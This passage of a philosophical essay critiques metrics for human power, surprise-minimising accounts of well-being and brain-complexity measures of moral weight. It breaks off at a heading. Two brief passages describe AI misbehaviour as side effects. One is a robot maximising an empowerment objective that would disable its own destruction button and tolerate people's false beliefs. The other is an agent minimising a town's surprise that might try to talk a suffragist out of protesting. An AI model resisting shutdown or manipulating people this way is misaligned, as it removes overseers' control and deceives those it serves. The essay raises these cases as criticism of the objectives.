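Heitzig and Potham's 2025 metric starts from goals. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate the probability V(*g*) that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is then

W = log₂ Σ V(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. If someone can choose between *k* goals and be sure of success, W is log₂ *k*, just like empowerment. The exponent gives extra credit for reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, each of which could lead to either of two further outcomes, is worth log₂(4 × ¼), or zero.

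Their metric also takes account of human mistakes. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham assume that people choose the right option more often than any wrong one, but go wrong more often as the menu gets longer. If β measures how reliably someone chooses, the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19. A menu of 19 options is then worth 2.4 bits, while a menu of 1,000 has negative value, even though its empowerment under the ordinary formula is nearly 10 bits.

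This makes the metric more realistic for most people, but it lowers the scores of people who find choosing difficult. If dementia reduces a woman's β to 1, a choice between tea and coffee gives her about 0.1 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who always gets what they meant to ask for.

Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a small simulated world where a locked door separated a person from most of the places they might want to go. A robot did not know which place the person wanted to reach, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

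### Protecting a person's last choice

A low score is less worrying if it entitles someone to help. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) uses a list of axioms to derive a rule for combining many people's power. Some of the axioms are familiar from welfare economics. It must not matter who has which amount of power, and moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must count as an improvement, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. Others are less common. Adding an all-powerful person must change nothing, because the rule is about people who lack power, and there must be some losses to one person that no gain to an equally powerful person could make up for.

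With a few further axioms, the only rule left, apart from the choice of unit, is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is each person's power in bits and ξ, which is greater than zero, sets how strongly the rule favours the least powerful. In 2025 they had chosen ξ = 1 so that taking away a person's last yes-or-no choice could never be worth it for the sake of one other person. To see how this works, suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to zero, that person alone contributes 1, and the total is above 1 however much the other gains.

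This protection is limited, because the rule still allows taking away one person's only choice if two others go from two options to eight. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one drops to zero and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which the rule counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against *k* others if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, so protecting a person against the gains of 1,000 others requires a ξ of about 10.

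Such a high value of ξ causes the opposite problem. With ξ = 10, raising one person from zero to 0.1 bits would justify reducing 1,000 others from 10 bits each to 1.1, or from about a thousand options to about two. The paper acknowledges that some of its axioms may look extreme, and defends them on the grounds that everybody has certain minimal rights.

The rule also needs a fixed list of people. Suppose ten adults have 10 bits each. With ξ = 1, their aggregate power is 6.7 bits. If they have a baby with 1 bit, the aggregate falls to about 1 bit. If we drop people from the list when they die, the baby's death would raise it again, much as a death could improve the score under the egalitarian rule for logical depth. Keeping the dead on the list with zero power avoids this, but a birth could still lower the aggregate. Heitzig and Potham say population ethics is likely to become an issue in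 large applications, but they don't offer a rule for it in the paper.

They also list some side effects. A robot that maximised this objective would probably disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if someone pressed the button. It might also allow or even encourage people's false beliefs about one another where the truth would make it harder for everyone to reach their goals.

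The paper draws on Sen's capability approach and adds two things that empowerment lacked, a link to goals and a concern for those with the least. But one of its axioms requires that a person's power depend only on how achievable their possible goals are, not on what those goals are, so someone who could choose between three terrible outcomes still has 1.58 bits of power.

### Control that helps nobody

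Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how far apart control and success can be. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can give them one of two things:

- **A board of seven switches.** At each step, the person can flip one switch or do nothing. This makes eight options per step and 9 bits in total, but while the board is on, they can't reach any of their goals.
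- **Access to all four goals.** The person can reach any one of them, at any of the three steps, or none. This makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximises empowerment will choose the switchboard. With more switches or more time, the gap can be as large as we like.

Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors therefore introduce a quantity in between, called goal revelation. It is the mutual information between the person's goal and what happens, so it measures how much an observer could learn about what the person wanted. It is zero for the switchboard and 2 bits for access to the goals, which is the most it can be with four equally likely goals. They prove that

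floor set by achievable goals ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

If people can reliably get what they want, then what happens must reveal their goals, and they must have some control over it. But goal revelation and control don't guarantee that people get what they want. Someone with two possible goals might use a device that delivers the right one 90% of the time. If an engineer swaps the device's two wires, goal revelation stays the same, but the person now gets what they wanted only 10% of the time. The carer who always does the opposite of what the paralysed woman asks is an extreme case of this.

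Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments designed to exclude both problems. Even there, the same situation out of 50 scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation only 58% of the time. They do not claim that any of these quantities is a safe objective for an AI. They suggest using records of how often people achieve their goals to monitor how much power a system's users still have, and warn against rewarding the system for its own score.

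All of these results depend on which possible goals are listed. A monk will seem to have little power if the list contains only goals that require money or travel, but he may have as much as he wants if it includes praying undisturbed. So whoever writes the list still has to decide which abilities matter, as Nussbaum does openly.

A better list would still not help the girl whose parents anticipate her needs. In this model, a goal can affect the world only through the person's own actions. If she behaves the same way whatever she wants, and no two of her possible goals can both come true, her power is at most zero, even if her parents always guess correctly what she wants.

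## The view that living well means being seldom surprised

The girl whose parents anticipate her needs has almost no control over what happens to her, but little of it surprises her. Her life is excellent if a good life is one with few surprises. This view is roughly the opposite of the view that novelty is valuable. It draws on the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how brains and other living systems work.

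### Free energy and surprisal

A living body can survive in only a few of its possible states. *Digital Being* (2024) gives the example of human body temperature, which stays close to 37°C. A shift in either direction produces a prediction error, a mismatch between what the brain predicts and what it senses. According to the free-energy principle, an organism has a model that gives high probability to the states it needs to be in, and it stays alive by keeping to those states, which means keeping its surprisal low.

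An organism usually can't calculate its surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate free energy instead:

F = Σ *q*(*s*) log₂ [*q*(*s*) / *p*(*s*, *o*)] = *D* + surprisal of *o*.

Here *o* is what the organism senses, *s* is a possible cause of it, *p* is the probability under its model, and *q* is how strongly it believes in each cause. *D* measures how far those beliefs are from the ones it would hold if it reasoned perfectly from its model. Since *D* is never negative, free energy is never less than surprisal.

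Suppose a rabbit's model gives equal probability to a fox and to wind alone before the rabbit hears a rustle. The model gives a rustle a probability of 0.8 if there is a fox and 0.2 if there is only wind. The overall probability of a rustle is then 0.5, so its surprisal is 1 bit.

- If the rabbit still thinks that a fox and the wind are equally likely, its free energy is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) = 1.32 bits.
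- If it raises its belief in the fox to 0.8, its free energy is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1) = 1 bit.

The rabbit cannot bring its free energy below 1 bit by changing its beliefs. To lower it further, the rabbit has to act, for example by going down its burrow, where it expects silence and finds it. Researchers call this way of choosing actions active inference. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, point out that active inference replaces desired states with expected ones. A rabbit that expected to visit foxes would visit them, and would probably leave few descendants.

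### From describing life to judging it

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the free-energy principle through a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston calls the principle "just a characterization of biological systems that exist" and compares it to natural selection, though his summary, "avoid surprises and you will last longer", sounds like advice. He adds that we could rank woodland creatures by their average surprise, but he means this as a ranking of how well they are adapted, and a very well-adapted species can still have miserable members.

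Other researchers have used active inference to study well-being. In *A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework*, Smith, Varshney and colleagues (2022) propose that a few parameters of active inference models could explain why well-being differs between people and cultures, and suggest ways to improve it. In *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being*, Mauro (2026) describes well-being as staying within a range of bodily and emotional states that a person expects and prefers. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025) comes closer to a policy, proposing AI agents that help people reduce their prediction errors and that make trade-offs between people to increase the well-being of a group.

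The case for counting low surprise as good is that some kinds of surprise are terrible. Someone who never knows whether they will have a home next month can't plan anything, and Mauro links long-lasting uncertainty that people can't control to anxiety, helplessness and depression. Mauro nevertheless denies that well-being is minimal surprise, so her account is less strict than the simple view that a life goes better the less it surprises the person living it. But her account still depends on what people expect, and that dependence is the simple view's biggest problem.

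### The dark room

The best-known objection to the free-energy principle is that an organism that wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, empty room and stay there. Friston replies that this confuses the entropy of sensations, which is very low in a dark room, with surprisal, which also depends on the organism's model. Human models predict food, light and company, so we would find the room more and more surprising and leave. Some cave animals stay in the dark because evolution has fitted them to it.

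Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), doubt that hunger would drive us out of a dark room. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who observes that someone lying in the dark could accurately predict that they would get hungrier and then die. Friston can answer that we also make predictions about ourselves, such as that we won't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone think this is either false or trivial. If we explain dancing by a prediction that we will dance, and giving to charity by a prediction that we will give, we can explain any behaviour.

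Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answer that the predictions that move us to act are optimistic. A body keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine, and this expectation makes the person look for food. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by adding a drip and a thermostat to the room. These satisfy every expectation the body has, yet most people would still want to leave. Expecting to see friends and go on hikes could explain why, but those predictions count as optimistic only because people want these things. An ascetic might instead be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation.

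Sun and Firestone also point out that people often try to prove their own predictions wrong. If you expect to drink too much tonight, you might take less cash and ask your friends to watch you. If predictions worked as the theory requires, expecting to drink too much would make you drink more. I think this is the hardest case for the reply, because the drinker expects one thing and wants another, and the theory has only one state to represent both.

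In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) reply instead that an organism minimising its prediction error over the long term will explore, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. This explains a lot of curiosity but, as Sun and Firestone note, not why a terminally ill patient takes the exciting trip they have always dreamed of.

Computer simulations provide some evidence about what a surprise-minimiser would do. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built agents that learn from experience which states to expect and get a reward of log *p*(*s*) for reaching state *s*, so familiar states bring the highest reward. With no other reward, the agents learned to clear rows in Tetris, dodge fireballs in the game Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling over. In a maze, they went through more surprising states at first to reach a room their pursuers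 couldn't enter.

In all of these worlds, surprising things happen unless the agent prevents them. Berseth and colleagues say that in a static world their agent "may trivially find low entropy policies", which is the dark room problem again. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes an agent that can switch to maximising surprise when its surroundings are too quiet. So an agent that learns all its expectations from experience has little reason to leave a safe, dark room. Friston's reply works only if the agent has expectations that a long stay in the room would not change.

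That may be enough to explain why adults leave the dark room. But if low surprise makes a life good, the room is bad for us only because we expect something else. Friston and colleagues say that "neurodevelopment", as well as evolution, could fit an agent to a dark room. A child who grew up in one might find it unsurprising, but we would not conclude that the child was living well.

### Learning to expect hunger

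Suppose a labourer who has gone hungry most evenings for years puts the probability of going hungry tonight at 0.9, while a clerk who has nearly always had enough to eat puts their own at 0.01.

| Tonight | Surprisal for the labourer | Surprisal for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Goes hungry | 0.15 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Gets a meal | 3.32 bits | 0.01 bits |

Hunger is about 44 times as surprising for the clerk as for the labourer, who would find a meal more surprising than hunger. If there is only one meal, giving it to the clerk produces 0.17 bits of total surprisal, while giving it to the labourer produces 9.97. Anyone trying to minimise total surprise would feed the clerk tonight, and would have even more reason to do so tomorrow, because both people's expectations would be firmer.

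Looking further ahead doesn't remove the problem. If the labourer got the meal every evening from now on, both people would eventually adjust, and they would be no more surprised than if the clerk had got it. But the change itself would surprise them, so this standard always gives some advantage to whoever is used to eating.

A defender could reply that experience doesn't remove the body's expectation of glucose. Suppose this expectation adds 5 bits of surprisal for anyone who goes hungry. The labourer's surprisal is then 5.15 bits without a meal and 3.32 with one, which is a reason to feed the labourer if nobody else needs the meal. But if the clerk needs it too, one of them will go hungry either way, so the extra 5 bits appear in both totals. The total is 5.17 bits if the clerk eats and 14.97 if the labourer does, so the view still favours feeding the clerk.

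People can also lack things for which the body has no fixed expectation. Van de Cruys and colleagues give the example of a child who thinks of herself as a maths whiz, discovers that she isn't that good and lowers her expectations. This is sensible if she has judged her ability correctly. But she may lower her expectations just as far if her school never taught her properly, and the theory would count either adjustment as a success.

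Philosophers call a similar problem adaptive preferences. Ingrid Robeyns reviews the debate in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster compared such preferences to the fable of the fox that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In his account, people unknowingly give up a desire because it is painful to want what they can't have. Amartya Sen rejected happiness as a measure of well-being partly because someone who is hungry, ill and homeless may have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to people who don't want one of the central capabilities because injustice, ignorance or habit has distorted their preferences.

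There is some evidence that people adapt their preferences to deprivation, but it is limited. Tania Burchardt used a study of people born in Britain in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. David Clark reviewed research on poorer countries and found only limited support for the adaptation argument. Serene Khader warns that outsiders may mistake a hard choice between two goods for a distorted preference, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture.

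Low surprise is even easier to achieve in bad conditions than happiness. A prisoner has to find something to enjoy in prison to be happy there, but he only has to know what is coming to be unsurprised. He may hate the thin soup he gets every evening for twenty years and still come to expect it, so his expectations have adapted though his preferences haven't. Sen's objection to measuring well-being by happiness therefore applies more strongly to measuring it by surprise, where it doesn't depend on how common adaptive preferences are.

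### Feeling as falling prediction error

Joffily and Coricelli suggest that how good or bad we feel depends on whether free energy is falling or rising, and not on how much of it there is:

valence = −dF/dt.

In this theory, an emotion's valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant it is, depends on how free energy is changing. We feel good while free energy falls and bad while it rises. We feel hope if the fall is speeding up and happiness if it is slowing down. A rise that speeds up is felt as fear, and one that slows down as unhappiness. The theory fits the relief of getting warm after a cold walk, which fades once we have been indoors for a while.

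Valence is neutral whenever free energy is constant, whether high or low. A couple who have been content with the same walk and supper for years therefore score zero, and so does a labourer who has been hungry for as long as they can remember. This removes the advantage that the simple view gave to resignation, but it also treats steady contentment as no better than steady deprivation.

The period in which a person becomes resigned does even better. Suppose the clerk loses their job and goes hungry every evening. They remember 1 hungry evening in the last 100, and from now on estimate the probability of hunger from all the evenings they remember.

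| Hungry evening | Probability the clerk gave it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/100 | 6.64 bits |
| 2nd | 2/101 | 5.66 bits |
| 11th | 11/110 | 3.32 bits |
| 101st | 101/200 | 0.99 bits |
| 366th | 366/465 | 0.35 bits |

The clerk's surprisal jumps on the first evening, which fits the shock of losing an income. It then falls every evening, by less each time. If the clerk's beliefs keep free energy close to surprisal, free energy falls in the same way. Joffily and Coricelli define happiness as this slowing fall in free energy, so by their definition the clerk is happy for a whole year of hunger.

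They could answer that an organism minimises free energy separately at each level of its model, from bodily sensations up to abstract beliefs, and that different levels can have different emotions at the same time. The clerk's body could be in distress while the clerk is getting used to the situation. That is plausible, and probably true of many people who have lived through something similar. But to judge how the clerk is doing overall, we would have to decide how much weight to give each level, which the formula doesn't specify. Joffily and Coricelli didn't need to decide this, because they wanted to explain how emotions adjust the speed of learning, not to compare lives.

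Adding up valence over a lifetime causes another problem. Every rise in free energy cancels an equal fall, so the total is simply

free energy at the beginning − free energy at the end.

If two people begin at 8 bits and end at 2, both have a lifetime total of 6 bits, even if one spent forty years in a happy marriage and the other spent them in prison. This would not follow if pleasure depended on the structure of each moment's experience, because later moments would not cancel earlier ones.

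Later work compares the change in free energy with what the person expected. *How mood tunes prediction* (2020) describes our general sense of how things are going as a reflection of how we expect free energy to change. Mauro describes happiness as the feeling that regulation is going better than expected, without using too much energy. This may well be accurate psychology, since people are often delighted by a small improvement they had given up hoping for and disappointed by a pay rise smaller than they had counted on.

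As a measure of how well someone's life is going, though, it again favours low expectations. A patient who expects their prediction error to rise by 2 bits is doing better than expected if it rises by only 1, while a neighbour who expects a fall of 2 bits and gets a fall of 1 is doing worse than expected, even though only the patient's error has risen. Steady contentment gets some credit under Mauro's corridor, since a contented couple stays well inside it. But she says that the body and brain shift their preferred states as conditions change, so prolonged deprivation might move the corridor too.

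### Migrants, explorers and dissenters

A woman who moves abroad to escape poverty will find the language, the food and the bus tickets surprising for months. Her sister, who stayed at home, knows how poor she will be next year. If living well means being seldom surprised, the sister has the better life, even if the migrant is glad every day that she left.

The migrant fares much better on Mauro's account. It includes psychological richness, which means having varied experiences that change how a person sees the world, and she counts cultural dislocation among them. Such surprise is good for people as long as they can make sense of it. The same reasoning applies to explorers, but it works less well for a refugee who finds the new country overwhelming and who may have had the strongest reason to leave the old one.

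Some researchers have suggested that autistic people give unusual weight to prediction errors. This hypothesis is about perception, and even if true, it would not show that autistic people live worse lives. If an autistic man finds his office unbearably noisy, his employer could give him a quieter room or wait for him to get used to the noise. Either might reduce his prediction error, but he would probably think one was much better for him than the other.

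On this view, dissenters do badly because they insist on something their society doesn't provide. A woman who campaigns for the vote could reduce her prediction error by winning it or by giving up. Van de Cruys and colleagues explain a hunger striker as someone whose political expectations temporarily outweigh those of the body. That may explain why the striker refuses food, but it gives the government no reason to meet her demand rather than wait for her expectations to change.

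Her protest also surprises other people. If each of 1,000 neighbours gave it a probability of one in a hundred, the surprise is 6.64 bits each, or about 6,600 bits in total. An AI agent designed to minimise the whole town's prediction errors might therefore try to talk her out of it. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* aims at well-being over longer periods, so its agents could consider what she would gain by winning. But a town where women have never voted and don't expect to can be just as predictable as one where they vote, so to count that gain, the agents would have to value the vote for some reason other than the surprise it prevents.

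## Moral weight measured by the complexity of brain activity

A chess program can have many options, a thermostat can keep a room predictable and an archive can be deep, but most people think that nothing we do to these things could hurt them, because none of them is conscious. Neuroscientists have developed measures of complexity that aim to pick out the beings and states that are. Someone who wanted to weigh lives with such a measure could argue like this:

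1. Consciousness matters morally.
2. The complexity of the activity in a brain tracks consciousness.
3. Therefore, the more complex the activity in someone's brain, the more that person counts.

Most of the evidence for measuring moral weight by the complexity of brain activity concerns whether someone is conscious at all. To use it to decide how much someone counts, we would also have to accept that consciousness comes in degrees, that complexity measures the degree, and that a being with more consciousness has a stronger moral claim on us.

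Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who created integrated information theory, holds that consciousness comes in degrees, which a quantity called Φ (phi) measures. His claim is about consciousness rather than moral worth. Some writers on animal welfare come closer to measuring moral worth by brain complexity, because they weight an animal's welfare by how many neurons it has. The research organisation Rethink Priorities rejects using neuron counts alone for this purpose. Doctors can measure brain complexity to find out whether an unresponsive patient is conscious without taking a position on whether complexity determines moral worth.

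### Integrated information

Φ measures how much the parts of a system influence each other, beyond what each does on its own. It has several competing definitions. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an early one that we can calculate by hand for two switches, A and B. Each switch is on or off, and its state updates at every tick. To find A's influence on B, we hold B at its current state, set A at random, and calculate the entropy of B's next state. We then do the same for B's influence on A and add the two numbers to get Φ.

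| How the switches work | A's influence on B | B's influence on A | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies its own last state | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A copies itself, and B copies A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Each copies the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The first and last pairs each have four possible states, so each has an entropy of 2 bits if we set the switches at random. Their Φ still differs, because the switches in the first pair aren't connected.

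For a larger system, we consider every way of dividing it into two groups and find the division across which the least influence passes, relative to the size of the smaller group. Φ is the influence across that division. A system with two unconnected halves has a Φ of zero, however complicated each half is.

A system of 300 parts has about 10⁹⁰ such divisions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A brain has billions of neurons, and Aaronson adds that we don't know its detailed wiring or which variables to include. Anyone who wanted to rank people by Φ would therefore have no scores to use.

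The theory also holds that when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* describes how a group could become conscious and its members stop being conscious if they communicated so intensely that the group's Φ exceeded their own. This could in principle happen to a couple in love. If moral weight followed Φ, the couple would then count morally but neither partner would.

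### Grids that outrank people

Aaronson's main objection is that simple machines can have an enormous Φ. One machine he describes stores a list of *n* numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and replaces them with the polynomial's values at *n* points. Every large group of outputs then depends about as strongly as possible on every large group of inputs. CD and DVD players use polynomials in a similar way to correct errors. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, the machine's Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for a human brain, though the machine does nothing we would call intelligent.

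Aaronson argues that Φ would not necessarily fall if we counted the influences between real logic gates, each of which connects to only a few others. He says that some error-correcting codes spread information just as widely through sparse connections.

The calculation also showed that the definition does not always give Φ a definite value. It fails to do so in the simplest version of the machine, where every division ties for the weakest. Aaronson fixed this by making half the outputs duplicates of the other half. This reduced the machine's integration but gave Φ a definite value, equal to half of all the information the machine holds.

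Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that such machines would be conscious and said that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be. (An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ.) A grid of *n* gates has a Φ of roughly √*n*, because cutting it down the middle severs about √*n* connections. A million gates would have a Φ of around 1,000. If the gates formed a line, cutting one connection would divide them, so Φ would stay tiny however long the line was.

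Φ, the measure of integrated information, has no upper limit, so if moral weight were proportional to Φ, a large enough grid of logic gates would outweigh any person. Someone with limited electricity could then have a reason to cut power to a hospital in order to run the logic gates.

One of Tononi's reasons for accepting that grids can be conscious is that common sense has been wrong before, for example about whether the Sun orbits the Earth. Aaronson compares the theory to a new thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. We would throw the thermometer away, because boiling water is one of the examples that tell us what we mean by "hot". In the same way, we begin with clear examples of what is conscious, such as ourselves, and of what is not, such as a wall.

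Another reason given for accepting the theory is that it follows from postulates about experience, such as that experience is unified. Aaronson is less sure of these postulates than he is that his toaster is unconscious. He also can't see how they lead to Φ in particular, since the definition of Φ has changed from one version of the theory to the next.

Tononi also asked readers to stare at a blank wall. We are aware of all its locations at once, and of which are near each other or to the left of others. From this, Tononi argued that some physical mechanism must have the same structure, as a grid does. Aaronson replied that we also see a rope as a series of ordered points, yet according to the theory, a line of logic gates is not conscious.

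Tononi's best evidence is that removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, whereas removing the cerebral cortex ends it, even though the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex only 16 billion. The theory can explain this, because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with each other. Aaronson points out that Tononi relies on ordinary judgement about the cerebellum but rejects it about the grid. For all we know, the cerebellum has its own experience but can't report it.

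Tononi could fairly reply that a theory that explains the brain deserves some trust when applied to other things, just as we use physics tested on Earth to understand the inside of stars. But many other theories could explain why the cerebellum matters less to consciousness, and they need not imply that a grid is conscious. The philosopher Adam Pautz (2018) also takes up Aaronson's objection, though he grants that the theory links consciousness to the physical world simply and elegantly.

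### Why conventional computers score so low

Integrated information theory measures how a machine's physical parts influence each other, not what the machine computes. Engineers build conventional computers out of modules that exchange data through narrow connections. Suppose two halves of a machine are joined by 64 wires that each carry one bit per clock tick. No program can send more than 64 bits per tick in either direction, even if each half stores billions of bits. Integration between the halves is therefore low, whatever software the machine runs.

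A conventional computer simulating a human brain in complete detail would score about as low as the same computer calculating a payroll. The simulated neurons would influence each other in the program, but physically they would be entries in memory that a processor updated a few at a time. Hardware whose parts physically influenced each other as neurons do could score much higher.

A defender can say that we shouldn't expect a simulated brain to feel anything, since a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. People who think that consciousness depends on what a system computes will find this unconvincing, because a simulated calculation is still a calculation. Aaronson is sure that Microsoft Word isn't conscious, but allows that a Word macro could conceivably be conscious if it passed the Turing test. If the computational view is right, the theory could give almost no weight to a simulated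 person in agony and a great deal to a grid that feels nothing.

### The adversarial test

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test of the theory in *Nature*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on which results would count against each. The rival was global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that we are conscious of information when the brain shares it widely. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images such as faces and letters.

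Both theories had mixed results. Integrated information theory correctly predicted that activity in parts of the back of the cortex would last as long as the image was visible. It also predicted that areas there would stay synchronised with each other, but they did not. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, but the researchers mostly did not find one.

The argument about the results had started two years earlier, when the researchers announced them before publication. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming worried about how the science media had portrayed the results. More than a hundred researchers then signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Critics renewed the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, and Tononi and his colleagues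 defended the theory in the same journal.

These results have little bearing on moral weight. The participants were all awake, and the test concerned where and when their brains responded to images. Nobody calculated their Φ, so even if every prediction had succeeded, we would not know whether people with a higher Φ are more conscious.

### Measuring the brain's response to a pulse

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced a measure that researchers can apply to real patients, the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. It takes from theories like Tononi's the idea that a conscious brain's activity is both widely connected and varied. Researchers calculate it in four steps:

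1. They hold a magnetic coil against the person's head and deliver a brief pulse, which makes neurons in one part of the cortex fire. They repeat this many times.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the response.
3. A computer estimates which parts of the cortex responded at each moment during roughly the next third of a second. It writes 1 for a significant response and 0 for none.
4. A compression algorithm measures how varied the resulting table of ones and zeros is, and the researchers adjust the result for the proportion of ones.

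In dreamless sleep, the pulse sets off a slow, stereotyped wave, so the table compresses well. The table also compresses well if the response stays near the coil, because nearly all the entries are zeros. When someone is awake, the response changes quickly and differs from place to place, so the table is harder to compress.

Casarotto, Comanducci and Rosanova (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, tested PCI on 150 people, some healthy and some brain-injured but able to communicate. All could report whether they had been conscious, including after waking from a dream. A cutoff of 0.31 separated all the conscious states from all the unconscious ones. Dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, during which people can have vivid experiences without responding to anything, scored above the cutoff, while dreamless sleep and several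 other kinds of anaesthesia scored below it.

The researchers then applied the cutoff to 81 patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 in a minimally conscious state, who sometimes showed purposeful behaviour, 36 scored above the cutoff. The other 43 were in a vegetative state and showed only reflexes, but 9 of them also scored above it, and doctors could easily have taken those nine for unconscious.

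In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020), Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow and found high scores in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and in 4 of 11 patients who showed only reflexes. Six months later, one of those four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the fourth's condition was unknown. These outcomes are weak evidence of whether the four had been conscious when tested, because someone can be conscious for years without recovering any movement.

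*Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who seemed vegetative on several other kinds of test but whose PCI suggested consciousness. Such a result could matter a great deal, because a patient's level of consciousness may affect whether the family agrees to withdraw life support, according to a trial description on TrialX. The trial aims to show that the method can detect 95% of conscious patients, but even if it succeeds, the method could still miss one conscious patient in twenty.

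PCI is a fairly good stand-in for consciousness in these studies. Aaronson's objection does little to undermine it, because researchers checked it against people's own reports and use it only on brains. Aaronson also allows that integration may be a decent rule of thumb for finding the parts of the brain that matter for consciousness.

### From a cutoff to a ranking

Suppose one patient has a PCI of 0.32 and another has 0.64. Both scores are above the cutoff, so both patients are probably conscious. If we used PCI as a moral weight, the second patient's pain would count twice as much as the first's. The 2016 validation study doesn't support this weighting, because it compared conscious states with unconscious ones, not conscious people with each other.

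The patient data also give some reason to doubt such a ranking. Sinitsyn and colleagues found no significant difference in PCI between minimally conscious patients with more and less complex behaviour, though with only 12 patients they could easily have missed one. Across the two studies, 3 of the 50 minimally conscious patients did not score above the cutoff, so PCI misdiagnosed them. If PCI were used to measure worth, these three would count for less than others who behaved just as purposefully.

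The score also depends on how researchers measure it. They use the highest value from all the places they stimulate, so testing another place can raise a patient's score but never lower it. In Moscow, researchers could test only one place in half the patients, because of brain damage or fatigue, and they acknowledge that this may have made some scores too low. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* warns that a common method of cleaning the recordings may remove some real brain signals along with the interference. Doctors can allow for these problems when they make a diagnosis, but it would be absurd for a patient's moral weight to rise because a technician had time to test another place.

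Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, compared 28 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 27 healthy people, all of them awake. They used a newer version of the index with a different scale, so we can't compare its scores with the 0.31 cutoff. The average was 20.1 for the people with Alzheimer's and 28.2 for the healthy people. They suggest that the gap may reflect damage to conscious processes such as attention and memory.

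That may be right, but if we used these averages as moral weights, a person with early Alzheimer's would count about 29% less than a healthy one, and a dentist would have less reason to give them an anaesthetic. Poor memory might make someone forget the pain sooner, but that doesn't mean the drill hurts them less.

### Waking brains that look asleep

Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, usually have severe intellectual disabilities and little or no speech. They are plainly conscious when awake, since they do things on purpose. But their waking brains produce large, slow delta waves like those of deep sleep, with more than ten times the usual power at the peak frequency. A doctor who saw only a recording of this brain activity might conclude that the child was unconscious.

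*High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity* (Frohlich, Bird and colleagues, 2020) compared recordings of 35 of these children awake and asleep. Their brain activity was more complex when they were awake, even when the researchers compared the most abnormal waking activity with the parts of sleep least likely to include dreams.

This finding concerns changes within each child. It strengthens the case for complexity as a sign of consciousness, because complexity changed in the expected direction in a case where delta waves would have been misleading. It does not show that these children score as high as other children, or that lower scores would mean they felt less. Some of their scores varied with the type of mutation, which could not bias the main comparison because each child has the same mutation awake and asleep. But if we used the scores to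 rank the children against each other, some might count for less because of which piece of DNA they were missing.

### Higher scores under psychedelics

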